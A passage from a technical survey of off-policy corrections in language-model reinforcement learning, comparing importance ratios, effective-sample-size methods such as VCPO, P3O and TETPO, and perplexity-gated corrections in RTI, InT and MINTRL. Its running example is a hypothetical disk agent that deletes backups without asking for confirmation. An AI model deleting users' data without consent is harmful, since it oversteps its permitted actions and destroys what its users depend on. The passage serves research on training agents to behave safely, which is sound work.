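A common workaround is to replace π_old with a blend of β and π_now, although a blend of these two probabilities can't recover π_old. Guan and colleagues prove that the replacement only changes the bounds on the total ratio. For instance, if the blend is the geometric mean of β and π_now, each factor is the square root of the total ratio, so a clip bound of 1.004 on one factor is equivalent to a bound of about 1.008 on the total. When they removed the blend and applied the equivalent bounds directly, the training curve was almost identical.

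A training system can get π_old exactly by saving old versions of the model and reloading them, by running a separate model to compute the old probabilities, or by interrupting generation before each update and computing them while the old weights are still in place. In measurements on a 30-billion-parameter model, saving old versions took up to 76 GB of storage and added about three minutes to each training step. An approximation that needs fewer resources uses a moving average of the model's recent weights that counts newer versions more heavily. One implementation resets this average to the current model when fewer than 90% of tokens pass the filters. Without resets, the share of usable tokens in one run fell below 2%.

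The experiments used two models and five sets of customer-service and delivery tasks. The table gives the unweighted average of the five success rates, in percent.

| Source of π_old | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| A later checkpoint | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| Blend of β and π_now | 39.5 | 43.1 |
| Moving average of weights | 42.6 | 46.9 |
| Saved old versions | 44.2 | 47.8 |

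Using the correct probabilities raised scores by about five points over using a later checkpoint, and the moving average recovered most of that gain. The individual results look noisy, though. On one set of tasks, the larger model trained with a later checkpoint scored 18.3, below the smaller model's 19.8. Guan and colleagues limited the delay to three model versions and warn that the moving average may become unreliable with much longer delays.

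These repairs do not work for edited tokens, because a different term is missing. Guan and colleagues have β, the recorded sampling probability, and need π_old. For an edited token, the developer can compute π_old by running the agent's checkpoint over the new text, but β is the annotator's probability of writing that token. It can't be recovered from the agent's checkpoints or a moving average of them, so the total ratio is also unknown.

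At the time of the edit, the developer can still save the probability that the checkpoint assigns to the edited text and use it as a reference for clipping.

### Correcting tokens or whole trajectories

Even with the right denominators, single-token ratios leave out how likely the current policy is to reach each token. Hu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the agent's expected reward by

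$$2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t\varepsilon_t\Big)^2$$

where A_max is the largest advantage and ε_t is the largest possible total variation distance between the two policies at position *t*. This distance is 0 if the policies agree and 1 if they never choose the same token. Small differences therefore add up over a long trajectory. With a safety edit, a single position can be enough. If the annotator always opens with a question and the agent does so with probability 0.001, that position alone adds 0.999 to the sum, and the bound is already about twice the largest advantage.

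Li and colleagues' bound on the gap between token-level and sequence-level gradients grows even faster, as $e^D-1$, where D is the sum of the absolute log-ratios. For the confirmation question with a denominator of 1, this factor is about 120,000. The bound is uninformative here because the token and sequence weights all lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1.

Removing individual tokens doesn't solve the problem, because they remain in the history of every later token, so Hu and colleagues argue for accepting or rejecting whole trajectories. They tested both approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the same measure of drift and the same threshold. With whole-trajectory rejection, training was stable for all 2,160 steps, and accuracy on a set of competition problems ended at 53.1%. With token-level rejection, accuracy reached 51.9% but fell to 26.3% by step 1,237, and the training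 reward dropped almost to zero. The result supports their argument, but it comes from one small model and from stale runs rather than edited ones.

The test for a whole trajectory also has to allow for length. Li gives the example of a ratio of 1.1 per token, which multiplies to 2.6 over 10 tokens and about 13,780 over 100. But for text sampled from the behavior policy, the product usually shrinks, because the average log-ratio is −KL(β‖π). With a KL divergence of 0.01 per token, a typical product over 1,000 tokens is about 0.00005. A sequence-level filter would then reject the trajectory because its product is too small, while a truncated sequence weight would keep it but give it almost no influence.

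The geometric mean removes this dependence on length but makes the threshold hard to set. Li gives typical bounds of 0.999 and 1.001. In earlier runs with these bounds, Hu and colleagues rejected up to 99% of their data and training collapsed. Any trajectory shorter than about 6,200 tokens would fail this test if it contained a single token with a ratio of 500, even if every other ratio were 1.

Rejecting whole trajectories is reasonable for stale runs because the agent can generate fresh ones. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a threshold of 0.003 on their drift measure removed only 0.13% of trajectories. A hand-edited run is harder to replace. If the current agent almost never asks before deleting, a rejected hand-edited run may be the batch's only example of asking, and sampling more runs is unlikely to produce another.

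## Effective sample size as a training control: VCPO and its successors

Clipping, truncation and rejection use limits that the developer sets before training. Several newer methods instead set the limits from each batch's effective sample size (ESS). These methods were designed for stale runs, meaning runs sampled by an earlier version of the model. The sampling software had recorded every token's probability in those runs.

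### Smaller steps when a few runs dominate

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO) for asynchronous training, in which some machines generate runs while others update the model. It measures a run's staleness by its lag, the number of updates between the model version that sampled the run and the version that trains on it.

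VCPO multiplies the token ratios of each run to get one weight per run. It computes ESS from these weights before capping them, then divides ESS by the batch size N. If the weights are roughly unrelated to the gradients, the variance of the weighted gradient is about Var(g)/ESS instead of Var(g)/N, where g is the gradient from one run.

A common rule of thumb for the Adam optimizer scales the learning rate η with the square root of the batch size. VCPO replaces the batch size with ESS:

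$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{(\mathrm{ESS}/N)_{\text{now}}}{(\mathrm{ESS}/N)_{\text{no lag}}}}$$

If ESS falls to a quarter of its value without lag, the learning rate halves. Huang and colleagues measure this reference value at the start of a run without lag. As a fraction of the batch size, it was 1.0 for short mathematics answers but only 0.55 for a tool-use task with responses of up to 12,288 tokens.

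VCPO also replaces GRPO's baseline, the group mean subtracted from each reward, with the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2 R_i}{\sum_i w_i^2\,\lVert g_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is a run's weight, $R_i$ its reward and $g_i$ the gradient of its log-probability. Runs with large weights and large gradients cause most of the noise, so the baseline is close to their rewards. Computing the gradient sizes separately would double the computation in the backward pass, but Huang and colleagues' implementation makes a training step only 19% longer.

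In the disk agent's eight-run batch where the old checkpoint supplies the denominators, the edited run has a weight of 500, which VCPO caps at 8. This example assumes that only the edited run earns a reward and that all the gradients are the same size. With the group mean of 0.125 as the baseline, the edited run's gradient gets a multiplier of 8 × 0.875 = 7. VCPO's baseline, using the capped weight, is 64/71, or 0.90, which reduces the multiplier to 0.79. Each failed run's multiplier goes from −0.125 to −0.90.

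Changing the baseline affects only the noise when the ratios are exact, because the weighted gradients then average to zero under the behavior policy. They generally don't average to zero if a weight is capped or a probability is replaced by a substitute, so the baseline also changes the average update.

### How well ESS predicts a collapse

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with lags of up to 10 updates and importance weights capped at 8. ESS declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampling and current policies then rose sharply, and accuracy dropped. The order was the same for a smaller model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

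The conference page for *Stable Asynchrony* calls ESS "a reliable leading indicator" of training collapse. The evidence is a set of training curves. Huang and colleagues write that ESS collapses "shortly before" training does, but they don't say how many steps before, or how often ESS fell without a training collapse.

Huang and colleagues compared VCPO with clipping and masking on GSM8K at lags of up to 12 updates. They tried limits of 2 and 8 on token ratios, whole-response ratios and geometric means, both as caps and as masks that remove whatever exceeds the limit. Training eventually collapsed under these rules, while VCPO stayed stable. Capping whole-response ratios at 8 delayed the collapse longest, which is why VCPO includes this cap. Masking whole responses removed nearly all the data. They report the results as curves, without final scores. They also deliberately used older GPUs,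 whose numerical errors can make training collapse even without lag, so VCPO's advantage may be smaller on current hardware.

The reported final scores compare VCPO with synchronous training, which waits for fresh runs before each update. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle, and AIME 2025 is a math competition. The model could make up to five tool calls on each AIME problem.

| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU-hours, synchronous | GPU-hours, VCPO |
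|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

VCPO matched synchronous training while using fewer resources. The saving on the tool-use task was 2.5-fold, partly because training stopped after 220 steps instead of 300, and about 1.8-fold per step. In a separate stress test, training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates.

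These results don't prove that noisy gradients cause the collapse, because a lower learning rate also slows the model's drift away from the version that sampled the data, which would itself keep ESS high. A high ESS also doesn't guarantee that the model learns well. When Huang and colleagues tested a fixed learning rate ten times lower, training was more stable and ESS was similar to VCPO's, but the model learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy.

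### ESS as a cap and as a target

P3O (policy-on policy-off policy optimization) uses ESS to limit the weights themselves. Fakoor and colleagues first proposed it in 2019 for games and simulated robots, and adapted it to language models in *Let the Batch Decide*. It computes ESS from single-token ratios and divides it by the number of tokens to get a fraction *e*. For a token with advantage A, the loss is

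$$-\min(\rho_t,\,e)\,A\,\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\;+\;(1-e)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$$

where the software treats *e* and the weight min(ρ, *e*) as constants. If all the ratios are 1, *e* is 1 and the gradient is the same as GRPO's. If *e* falls to 0.5, no token gets a weight above 0.5, and a penalty of strength 0.5 pulls the model back towards the behavior policy. No token loses its gradient entirely, as it can under clipping.

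Fakoor and colleagues got their clearest result by training Qwen3-8B-Base on text that it generated in 8-bit arithmetic. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems was 22.8% before training. After 30 iterations, it was 52.9% with P3O and 2.9% with GRPO. In a separate comparison with little mismatch, P3O's final training reward was 0.510, while GRPO's ranged from 0.196 to 0.514 depending on the clipping bound. P3O, without any tuning, did about as well as GRPO with its best bound. All of these results come from single runs.

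TETPO, short for target-ESS tempered policy optimization, raises every weight to a power instead. Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues (2026), in *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)*, choose the largest exponent α for which the ESS of a group of G attempts at one problem reaches a target fraction κ:

$$\alpha^{*}=\max\left\{\alpha\in[0,1]:\ \frac{\left(\sum_i\rho_i^{\alpha}\right)^2}{\sum_i\rho_i^{2\alpha}}\ \ge\ \kappa G\right\}$$

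An exponent of 1 keeps the original weights, and an exponent of 0 makes them all equal. The target ESS can always be reached because equal weights give the maximum ESS. ESS never rises as the exponent increases, so a simple search finds the right exponent. TETPO then rescales the weights to average 1. Ctrl-R also raises its weights to a power, but uses an exponent of 0.2 for every run.

Raising the weights to an exponent below 1 biases the average. The old disk agent's logs, with exact weights of 2.5 and 0.625, have an ESS of 64%. Reaching TETPO's target of 85% requires lowering the exponent to 0.61, and the estimated share of runs in which the current agent asks is then 37% instead of 50%. In general, weighting with exponent $\alpha$ gives the average for a policy proportional to $\pi^{\alpha}\beta^{1-\alpha}$, which lies between the current policy $\pi$ and the behavior policy $\beta$.

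With lags of up to 32 updates, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with TETPO averaged 44.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. The best competing method, which masks tokens, averaged 42.3%, and GRPO averaged 34.2%. On Llama-3.2-3B, TETPO scored 18.5% and the best competitor 16.2%. Scores are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points for TETPO and its closest competitors. The comparison did not include VCPO.

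### Where to set the threshold

A developer who wants to act on a low ESS has to decide what counts as low. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue for one half, measured over single tokens, and relate it to the average log-ratio. Suppose the log-ratio of a token is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ². True importance ratios average 1 under the behavior policy, which requires σ² = −2μ. The average squared ratio is then

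$$\mathbb{E}_\beta[\rho^2]=e^{2\mu+2\sigma^2}=e^{-2\mu},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\mathrm{ESS}}{N}\to e^{2\mu}$$

This equals one half when μ is −0.35 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Because −μ is the per-token KL(β‖π), the ESS falls below half once that divergence exceeds 0.35 nats.

In practice the limit came much sooner. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown while the sampling machines kept the original model. ESS fell below half at step 11, when the average log-ratio was only −0.15, because a few tokens had very large ratios, which raised the average squared ratio more than a normal distribution would. Training with capped importance weights went wrong at about the same time. By step 30, the KL divergence between this model and one trained on fresh data was 152 times that between two models trained on fresh data. Li and colleagues saved this model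 only every five steps, so we can't easily tell whether the fall in ESS came first.

They then copied the current model to the sampling machines whenever ESS fell below half. With capped importance weights, this raised final accuracy from 0.5% to 36.6%, although one of the three runs still collapsed. Their own method, which combines the same trigger with clipping and a correction for numerical errors, reached 51.9%, compared with 57.6% for training on fresh data. ESS was a useful trigger here because the developer could respond by sampling new trajectories.

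Li and colleagues also retested VCPO on Qwen3-8B. The model scored 35.4% before training, 42.6% after training with VCPO, and 51.0% after training with capped importance weights and no adjustment of the learning rate. Each post-training score comes from one run of 40 steps, during which the sampling machines never received a newer model. Li and colleagues also used plain gradient descent, whereas VCPO's square-root rule was designed for Adam. Their result raises doubt that VCPO works in every setting, but it doesn't refute the original experiments.

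The threshold of 0.35 applies only to single-token ratios. If the log-ratios of different tokens are independent, the ESS of whole responses is $e^{2\mu T}$, where $\mu$ is the average log-ratio per token and $T$ is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens, this ESS falls to one half when $\mu$ is −0.00035, which helps explain why VCPO's reference value was already 0.55 on long tool-use responses. A warning level of 0.3, as in verl's sample code, or a target of 0.85, as in TETPO, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text and the kind of ratio.

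An edit can also violate the formula's assumption that the ratios average 1. With a denominator of 1, the ratios for the confirmation question's ten tokens average 0.65. Their average log-ratio is −1.17, from which the formula predicts an ESS of about 10%, but the actual ESS is 81%.

### The same controls on an edited run

Both P3O and TETPO have been run with slightly wrong denominators in their importance ratios. Fakoor and colleagues sampled text at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, but their software recorded the probabilities before the temperature adjustment, so neither the ratios nor ESS reflected the changed sampling. At 0.6, training collapsed with both P3O and GRPO on both models they tried.

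In TETPO's experiments, the sampler excluded unlikely tokens, but the software recorded the probabilities from before the exclusion, so the ratios are approximations, as Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge. They point out that their guarantees about ESS hold for any positive numbers, while the interpretation as a policy between π and β requires exact ratios. Similarly, TETPO will reach its target ESS with any positive substitute for an edit's probability, so reaching the target is no evidence that the substitute is right.

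The table applies the three methods to the disk agent's batch of eight runs, under the assumptions that every run is ten tokens long, only the edited run earns a reward, and VCPO's reference value is 1. The P3O column shows the push on the log-probability of the question's first token, where a positive number means asking becomes more likely. The TETPO column shows the edited run's weight before rescaling.

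| Denominator for the edit | VCPO, learning rate | P3O, push on the first token | TETPO, weight of the edited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current checkpoint, recomputed | 100% | +2.5 | 1 |
| 1, before training | 94% | +27 | 0.0000084 |
| Checkpoint from before training, after training | 36% | −0.94 | 2.5 |

With a recomputed denominator, all three methods treat the edited run as if the agent had written it. If VCPO's reference value were 0.55, as in the tool-use task, the learning rate would rise by 35%, because the formula has no upper limit.

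With a denominator of 1, P3O's large push comes almost entirely from the KL penalty. This denominator implies that the editor always writes this token, so the penalty, which pulls the model towards the editor, trains it to imitate the edit. The software estimates the penalty from the sampled token, and the resulting push on that token's log-probability is (1 − *e*)(1/ρ − 1), which here is 0.027 × 999, or about 27. Fakoor and colleagues note that this term grows without bound as the ratio approaches zero. The reward contributes only 0.0025, so P3O would push almost as hard if the scoring procedure had rated the edited run a failure.

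Once training has raised the first token's ratio, measured against the old checkpoint, to 500, VCPO cuts the learning rate to 36% of its usual value for all eight runs. P3O's cap drops to 0.017 for every token in the batch, and its penalty pulls the model back towards the old checkpoint, which rarely asked. This pull is more than 20 times as strong as the reward's effect, so the update makes the agent less likely to ask. TETPO reduces the weight from 500 to 2.5, or 2.1 after rescaling, which still exceeds its clipping bound of 1.2, so the edited run gets no gradient. These precautions hold back the correction here, though they are sensible for a stale run.

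The weight TETPO gives an edit can also change sharply with the number of edits in the group. Its target ESS for eight runs is 6.8. With a denominator of 1, a group with one edit has an ESS of about 7, which is above the target, so TETPO leaves the edit's weight at 8.4 in a million. With two such edits, the ESS is 6, so TETPO lowers the exponent to 0.13 to reach the target. Each edit then has a weight of 0.22, about 26,000 times its weight in the first group, even though the agent and the editor are the same.

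Even when the denominators are guesses, a low ESS means that a few runs will determine most of the update, as long as the developer computes it from the weights that training will use, including any cap. For example, when VCPO caps the edited run's weight at 8, the ESS of the batch is 3.2 and that run has 53% of the total weight. A low ESS is a reason to use a larger batch or a smaller step, but it does not identify why the weights are uneven.

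### Behaviour that is missing from the batch

When the editor always asks and the agent asks in only half its runs, ESS is at its maximum although the edits contain none of the agent's unconfirmed deletions. The average weight would reveal the problem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\beta}\!\left[\frac{\pi(z)}{\beta(z)}\right]=\sum_{z:\,\beta(z)>0}\pi(z)$$

This is the share of the current policy's behaviour that the editor might also have produced, which here is 0.5. ESS does not reflect this share, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves ESS unchanged. Fakoor and colleagues give the example of a batch in which every ratio is 0.5. P3O's cap is then 1 and its KL penalty is zero, as they would be for fresh data.

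The average weight is useful only with true denominators. A developer can estimate it for the decision to ask only by running the agent, and those runs would show directly how often the agent deletes without asking.

Li and colleagues found a related gap in models trained on stale text. When they used their method without refreshing the sampling machines, two of the three runs produced models that were less accurate than the untrained model and wrote very short answers. The KL divergence measured on the old model's text stayed normal, and the change appeared only when the trained models wrote their own answers. About 90% of the divergence from the original model then came from tokens to which the original model gave a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapse. The old model hardly ever wrote such tokens, so measurements on its text missed that the new model had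 started to. Measurements on an editor's text have the same limitation when an agent finds a new way to delete the backups.

Even when a batch covers all the agent's behaviour, ESS estimates only how much the gradient would vary if the developer drew another batch in the same way. With a nearly noise-free gradient, the agent might still learn something that holds only in the situations in the batch.

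Fakoor and colleagues' comparison of clipping bounds shows how far the two can diverge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on fresh answers of at most 1,024 tokens, so the ratios differed from 1 only because the sampling and training software differed. On AIME 2024, P3O raised accuracy from 2.9% to 16.5% when answers were limited to 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the trained model still scored 16.5%, but the untrained model scored 37.1%.

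## Filtering corrections by perplexity: Rollout-Time Intervention

Computing perplexity doesn't require the editor's probabilities, so a developer can use it to filter edits even when those probabilities are unknown. Rollout-Time Intervention (RTI), a method from Chen and colleagues (October 2026), repairs an agent's steps during a run and keeps a rewritten step only if its perplexity is low enough.

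### How RTI corrects a run

The agent first attempts each task eight times. If any attempt succeeds, RTI trains on the group with ordinary GRPO. If all eight fail, GRPO has no learning signal, so RTI runs the task again with three extra roles. All three roles use the agent's own model with different prompts.

The *validator* checks each step against the history and against information from the scoring procedure, such as the actions the task requires. It is prompted to flag only steps likely to make the task fail, and to accept detours and unusual orders of action. The *corrector* uses the validator's diagnosis to rewrite the step. It has to imitate the agent's style, change as little as possible and justify everything from the visible history. The *verifier* rejects corrections that reveal hidden information, invent a tool result or make no sense as a next step.

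In one customer-service task, a customer can't send picture messages. The agent tries to check the phone's network status, though only the customer can do that. The corrector keeps the plan but replaces the tool call with a request that the customer run the check. In another run, the corrector addresses the customer as John, a name the customer never gave, and the verifier rejects the correction.

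Chen and colleagues motivate the method with runs in which a single early mistake derails a capable agent, but their statistics for the telecom tasks suggest heavier editing. The validator flagged 57% of all steps, and the verifier accepted corrections for 59% of those. Accepted corrections therefore covered about a third of all steps, or more than four per run, before the perplexity filter removed some of them.

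### The gate and the token weight

The filter, which the paper calls a gate, accepts a correction if its perplexity under the agent's ordinary prompt is at most 5. Otherwise, the run continues with the agent's original step. If the corrected run earns the reward, it replaces one of the eight failures in the group.

The paper gives two reasons for the gate. Unlikely corrections could push the importance ratios outside GRPO's clipping range, and they could produce noisy gradients. The first reason is weaker than it looks. RTI recomputes the denominators, so every ratio starts at 1 regardless of perplexity, and clipping matters only once the model has changed.

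RTI also gives each corrected token a weight:

$$w_t=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{cal}}(u_t)}{\pi(u_t)},\;0.8,\;1.2\right)$$

Here π(u_t) is the probability of token u_t under the ordinary prompt, and π_cal(u_t) is its probability under the corrector's prompt, which includes the feedback. The weight is the reciprocal of an importance ratio, which would have π_cal in the denominator because the corrector wrote the text. Without the clip, RTI's weights would average 1 + χ²(π_cal‖π) over the corrector's text, whereas true importance ratios would average 1. The weight therefore emphasises the tokens that the feedback made more likely and does not correct for off-policy data.

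Suppose the corrector gives the disk agent's confirmation question the same probabilities as the editing model did in the worked example: 0.6 for the first token, 0.7 for the second and 0.9 for each of the rest.

| | First token | Second token | Each closing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratio | 0.0017 | 0.071 | 0.89 |
| Reciprocal | 600 | 14 | 1.125 |
| RTI's weight after clipping | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.125 |

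Weighting by the importance ratio would almost remove the decision to ask from the update. RTI gives it 7% more weight than the closing tokens. Most of the emphasis comes from the gradient, which, before any weighting, is five times as large for the first token's logit as for a closing token's.

The method's convergence theorem assumes the point in doubt, which is that the corrected runs' total contribution to the updates stays bounded however long training lasts. The assumed bound is proportional to the square of the clip width, so it would be zero if every weight were 1. But the corrected runs would still change the model in that case, as one of the paper's ablations confirms.

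### Results with an 8-billion-parameter agent

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on five sets of tasks. In the navigation tasks, the agent plans routes with a real map service. The telecom, retail and airline tasks come from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Claw-Eval-Hard20 has 20 difficult office, document and research tasks. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of attempts that succeed. In on-policy distillation, a larger model scores every token of the agent's own attempts.

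| Method | Navigation | Telecom | Retail | Airline | Claw-Eval-Hard20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.67 | 36.84 | 45.61 | 31.00 | 18.75 |
| GRPO | 35.33 | 36.84 | 67.54 | 46.50 | 22.50 |
| On-policy distillation | 37.33 | 55.26 | 68.42 | 47.50 | 26.25 |
| LUFFY | 36.00 | 49.12 | 71.93 | 46.00 | 30.00 |
| RTI | 57.33 | 61.40 | 73.68 | 56.00 | 50.00 |

The agent receives no corrections during these tests, so the corrections did transfer to its own behaviour, at least for completing tasks. The Claw-Eval-Hard20 test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, which are eight variants of each test task. But a stronger agent, Qwen3.5-9B, also improved on 179 other Claw-Eval tasks after the same training, succeeding in 62.92% of attempts with RTI, compared with 56.56% with GRPO and 54.34% without training.

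Chen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which ones matter. The "all four" columns give the percentage of tasks the agent solved in all four attempts.

| Version | Telecom, pass@1 | Telecom, all four | Navigation, pass@1 | Navigation, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.84 | 10.53 | 35.33 | 24.67 |
| RTI without the verifier | 38.60 | 14.91 | 26.00 | 7.33 |
| RTI without the gate | 54.39 | 18.42 | 50.00 | 24.00 |
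| RTI without the token weight | 60.53 | 20.18 | 55.33 | 33.33 |
| RTI | 61.40 | 31.58 | 57.33 | 39.33 |

The verifier matters most because, without it, corrections that leak hidden information reach the training data, and the agent can't reproduce them when that information is missing. The gate matters second most. Removing it lowers pass@1 on telecom by 7 points and reduces the number of tasks solved in all four attempts from 36 to 21 out of 114. But more than two thirds of RTI's pass@1 gain over GRPO remains without the gate, so admitting high-perplexity corrections did not stop the agent from learning.

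The size of the gate's effect is uncertain. On telecom, the reported success rate is 54.39% without the gate and 61.40% with full RTI, a gain of 7 points. The average success rate over two attempts at each task can also be computed, by averaging the share of tasks with at least one success and the share with two. Without the gate, these shares are 68.42% and 27.19%, which average 47.8%. For full RTI the average is 64.9%, a gain of 17 points. The two measures presumably cover different attempts. The tables also give no spread over repeated training runs.

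Chen and colleagues also tested thresholds of 0, 3, 5 and 20 on the navigation tasks, along with a run without the gate. Perplexity is never below 1, so a threshold of 0 rejects every correction, and training then went much as it did with GRPO. The share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts ended highest with a threshold of 5. A threshold of 3 seemed to discard too many useful corrections, while 20 produced the most erratic curve. Without the gate, the curve levelled off "clearly lower". In the ablation, however, the same measure on the same tasks is 66.00% with the gate and 65.33% without, a difference of one task in 150. The gate's benefit on navigation is much clearer in how consistently the agent succeeds.

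### What the comparisons leave open

The comparison between RTI and LUFFY changes several things at once. LUFFY uses complete runs by a stronger model, here Qwen3-235B, with a denominator of 1. Qwen3-235B can supply an example only when it completes the task, which it does in 44.74% of telecom attempts and 20.00% of attempts on Claw-Eval-Hard20. RTI's corrector is a much smaller model, but its prompt includes the hidden evaluation criteria. Chen and colleagues also use LUFFY's outside runs only after all eight attempts fail, whereas the original method includes one for every problem. RTI's lead could come from the corrector's access to the evaluation criteria, the shorter corrections or the filtering.

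GRPO's result on telecom is also odd, because it ended with the same score as the untrained model while two other on-policy methods reached about 45%. During RTI's training, only 15% of telecom groups had no successful runs. That figure comes from an improving agent, but it suggests that GRPO also had successes to learn from in most groups. A lack of successful runs probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

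With Qwen3.5-9B, the gap on telecom disappears. The untrained agent already succeeds in 92.11% of attempts, and LUFFY and RTI both reach 96.49%. RTI keeps a large lead only on Claw-Eval-Hard20, where it scores 85.00% against LUFFY's 61.25%.

On those 20 tasks, Chen and colleagues also had a 397-billion-parameter model correct the 9-billion-parameter agent. The agent learned less from these corrections than from its own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the larger model's corrections are harder to learn because they are further from the agent's distribution. This is plausible, but a threshold of 5 probably also rejects more of the larger model's corrections, so the agent may have trained on fewer of them. The evidence is a set of training curves, and each task counts for 5 percentage points.

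The paper reports that the perplexity of successful corrections fell during training, and takes this as further evidence of transfer, with the agent absorbing the corrections. But the agent and the corrector are the same model, so training changes both. The perplexity of the corrections would also fall if training made the model's writing more predictable in general.

These scores mainly measure task success, and none measures safety separately. The confirmation rule in the retail and airline tasks is close to what the disk agent needs to learn. But the benchmark checks the final state of the database and a list of conditions for each task, so an agent that makes the right change without asking could presumably pass unless one of those conditions requires asking. The results don't include how often the trained agent asks. Claw-Eval multiplies its task score by a safety rating, so unsafe conduct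 can turn a success into a failure. But the paper reports only the combined score, which can rise without any improvement in safety if the agent completes more tasks.

### What an average hides

The confirmation question has a perplexity of about 3.2, so it passes RTI's gate even though the agent gives its decisive first token a probability of only 0.001. It would have failed with a threshold of 3. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a token with probability *p* multiplies the perplexity of a *T*-token text by

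$$p^{-1/T}$$

For the question's first token, this factor is 2.0 in a 10-token text and 1.035 in a 200-token text. RTI's corrections are usually much longer than 10 tokens because RTI rewrites the reasoning along with the action.

The table applies the gate to four possible edits. In the first three, the agent makes the same decision to ask. The first two tokens of each have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05, and every other token has a probability of 0.8.

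| Edit | Perplexity | Result with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The ten-token question | 3.2 | Passes |
| A five-token version | 8.3 | Fails |
| The question with 190 more tokens of explanation | 1.3 | Passes |
| Ten tokens with probability 0.15 each | 6.7 | Fails |

The terse question fails the perplexity filter and the wordy one passes easily, although the agent is equally unlikely to begin either. The last edit, which might be a list of unusual file names, contains no surprising decision.

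Perplexities of ordinary text show the same effects. In examples from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a text full of repetitions and a very simple one had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. According to the paper, a new word raises perplexity most in short sentences, which have little context to make it predictable.

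*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of sentences that differ in a few pivotal tokens and calculates what share of the perplexity difference those tokens explain. A developer could similarly measure how much of an edit's total negative log-probability comes from its pivotal tokens. The first two tokens account for 85% of the total in the ten-token question and 18% in the 200-token version.

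For a safety edit, the averaging is partly an advantage. A gate based on the least likely token would reject the confirmation question because of the decision the edit is meant to teach. With averaging, the question would pass even if its first token had a probability of about one in 80,000, as long as the probabilities of the other nine tokens stayed the same. A low perplexity is therefore not evidence that the agent is close to asking, or that a few updates will get it there.

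### Training on a single corrected step

RTI can rewrite many steps in a run, whereas *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) corrects only the first wrong one. The model compares its failed attempt at a mathematics problem with a reference solution, finds the first error and writes one replacement step. It then continues from there without further help.

On 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each, continuing from the replacement step raised the success rate from 0.07% to 1.56%. The model solved 80 of the problems at least once in 32 tries when it continued from the replacement step, compared with 29 when it continued from the original error. When the model wrote the replacement steps without access to the reference solution, the success rate rose to only 0.17%.

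The training method is SFT on the corrected attempts, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues tested which parts of an attempt to include in the SFT and measured the result before reinforcement learning.

| Text used for SFT | Problems solved at least once, out of 235 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps before the error and the correction | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including corrections that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
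| The correction alone | 162 | 2.87% |
| Everything, including the continuation after the correction | 111 | 2.31% |

They explain the first part by saying that a model trained only on the correction may start its next attempt differently and make a different mistake that the correction doesn't help with. They argue that training on the continuation narrows the range of solutions the model then explores.

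For the disk agent, this suggests training on the run up to and including the question and leaving out the rest. But Yang and colleagues keep only the steps before the first error, and the disk agent's first error may be the thought that old backups are expendable. An annotator who edits only the tool call leaves that thought in place, so SFT on the earlier steps would reinforce the reasoning that leads to deletion.

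After reinforcement learning, the model averaged 33.7 with InT and 28.3 without the SFT stage. These averages include the reward on the training problems, and on the four test sets alone they are 34.9 and 32.0. SFT on the reference solutions followed by reinforcement learning gave 21.2, below the untrained model's 25.1.

Yang and colleagues also ranked several sources of training text by average log-probability under the untrained model. InT's text was the most likely and the reference solutions were the least likely, and the trained models' performance closely followed this order. They caution that the relationship may not be causal. The ranking also has the averaging problem, because InT's corrections are typically under 200 tokens long, while a full attempt averages nearly 7,000. Most of the text in an InT example is therefore the model's own, so a high average likelihood mainly reflects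 how short the correction is and is weak evidence that the correction itself is likely.

Some evidence suggests that a short correction can be enough to redirect a model. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) changed single tokens of a student model's text to match a teacher's choice, and the entropy of the student's next-token predictions returned close to normal after about 40 tokens. Along the teacher's own solutions, 73.4% of the stretches where the two models diverged were one token long, and fewer than 1% reached five. But low entropy only means that a model has a clear continuation, which for a disk agent could be to go back to deleting the folder.

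### MInTRL: at most 64 tokens at a time

*MINTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) limits the length of each correction directly. A judge reviews a model's solution as the model writes it, after every 512 tokens in mathematics and every 128 in programming, up to four times per solution. If the judge finds an error, it cuts the text there, and a second model call adds a correction of up to 64 tokens. The first model then continues the solution.

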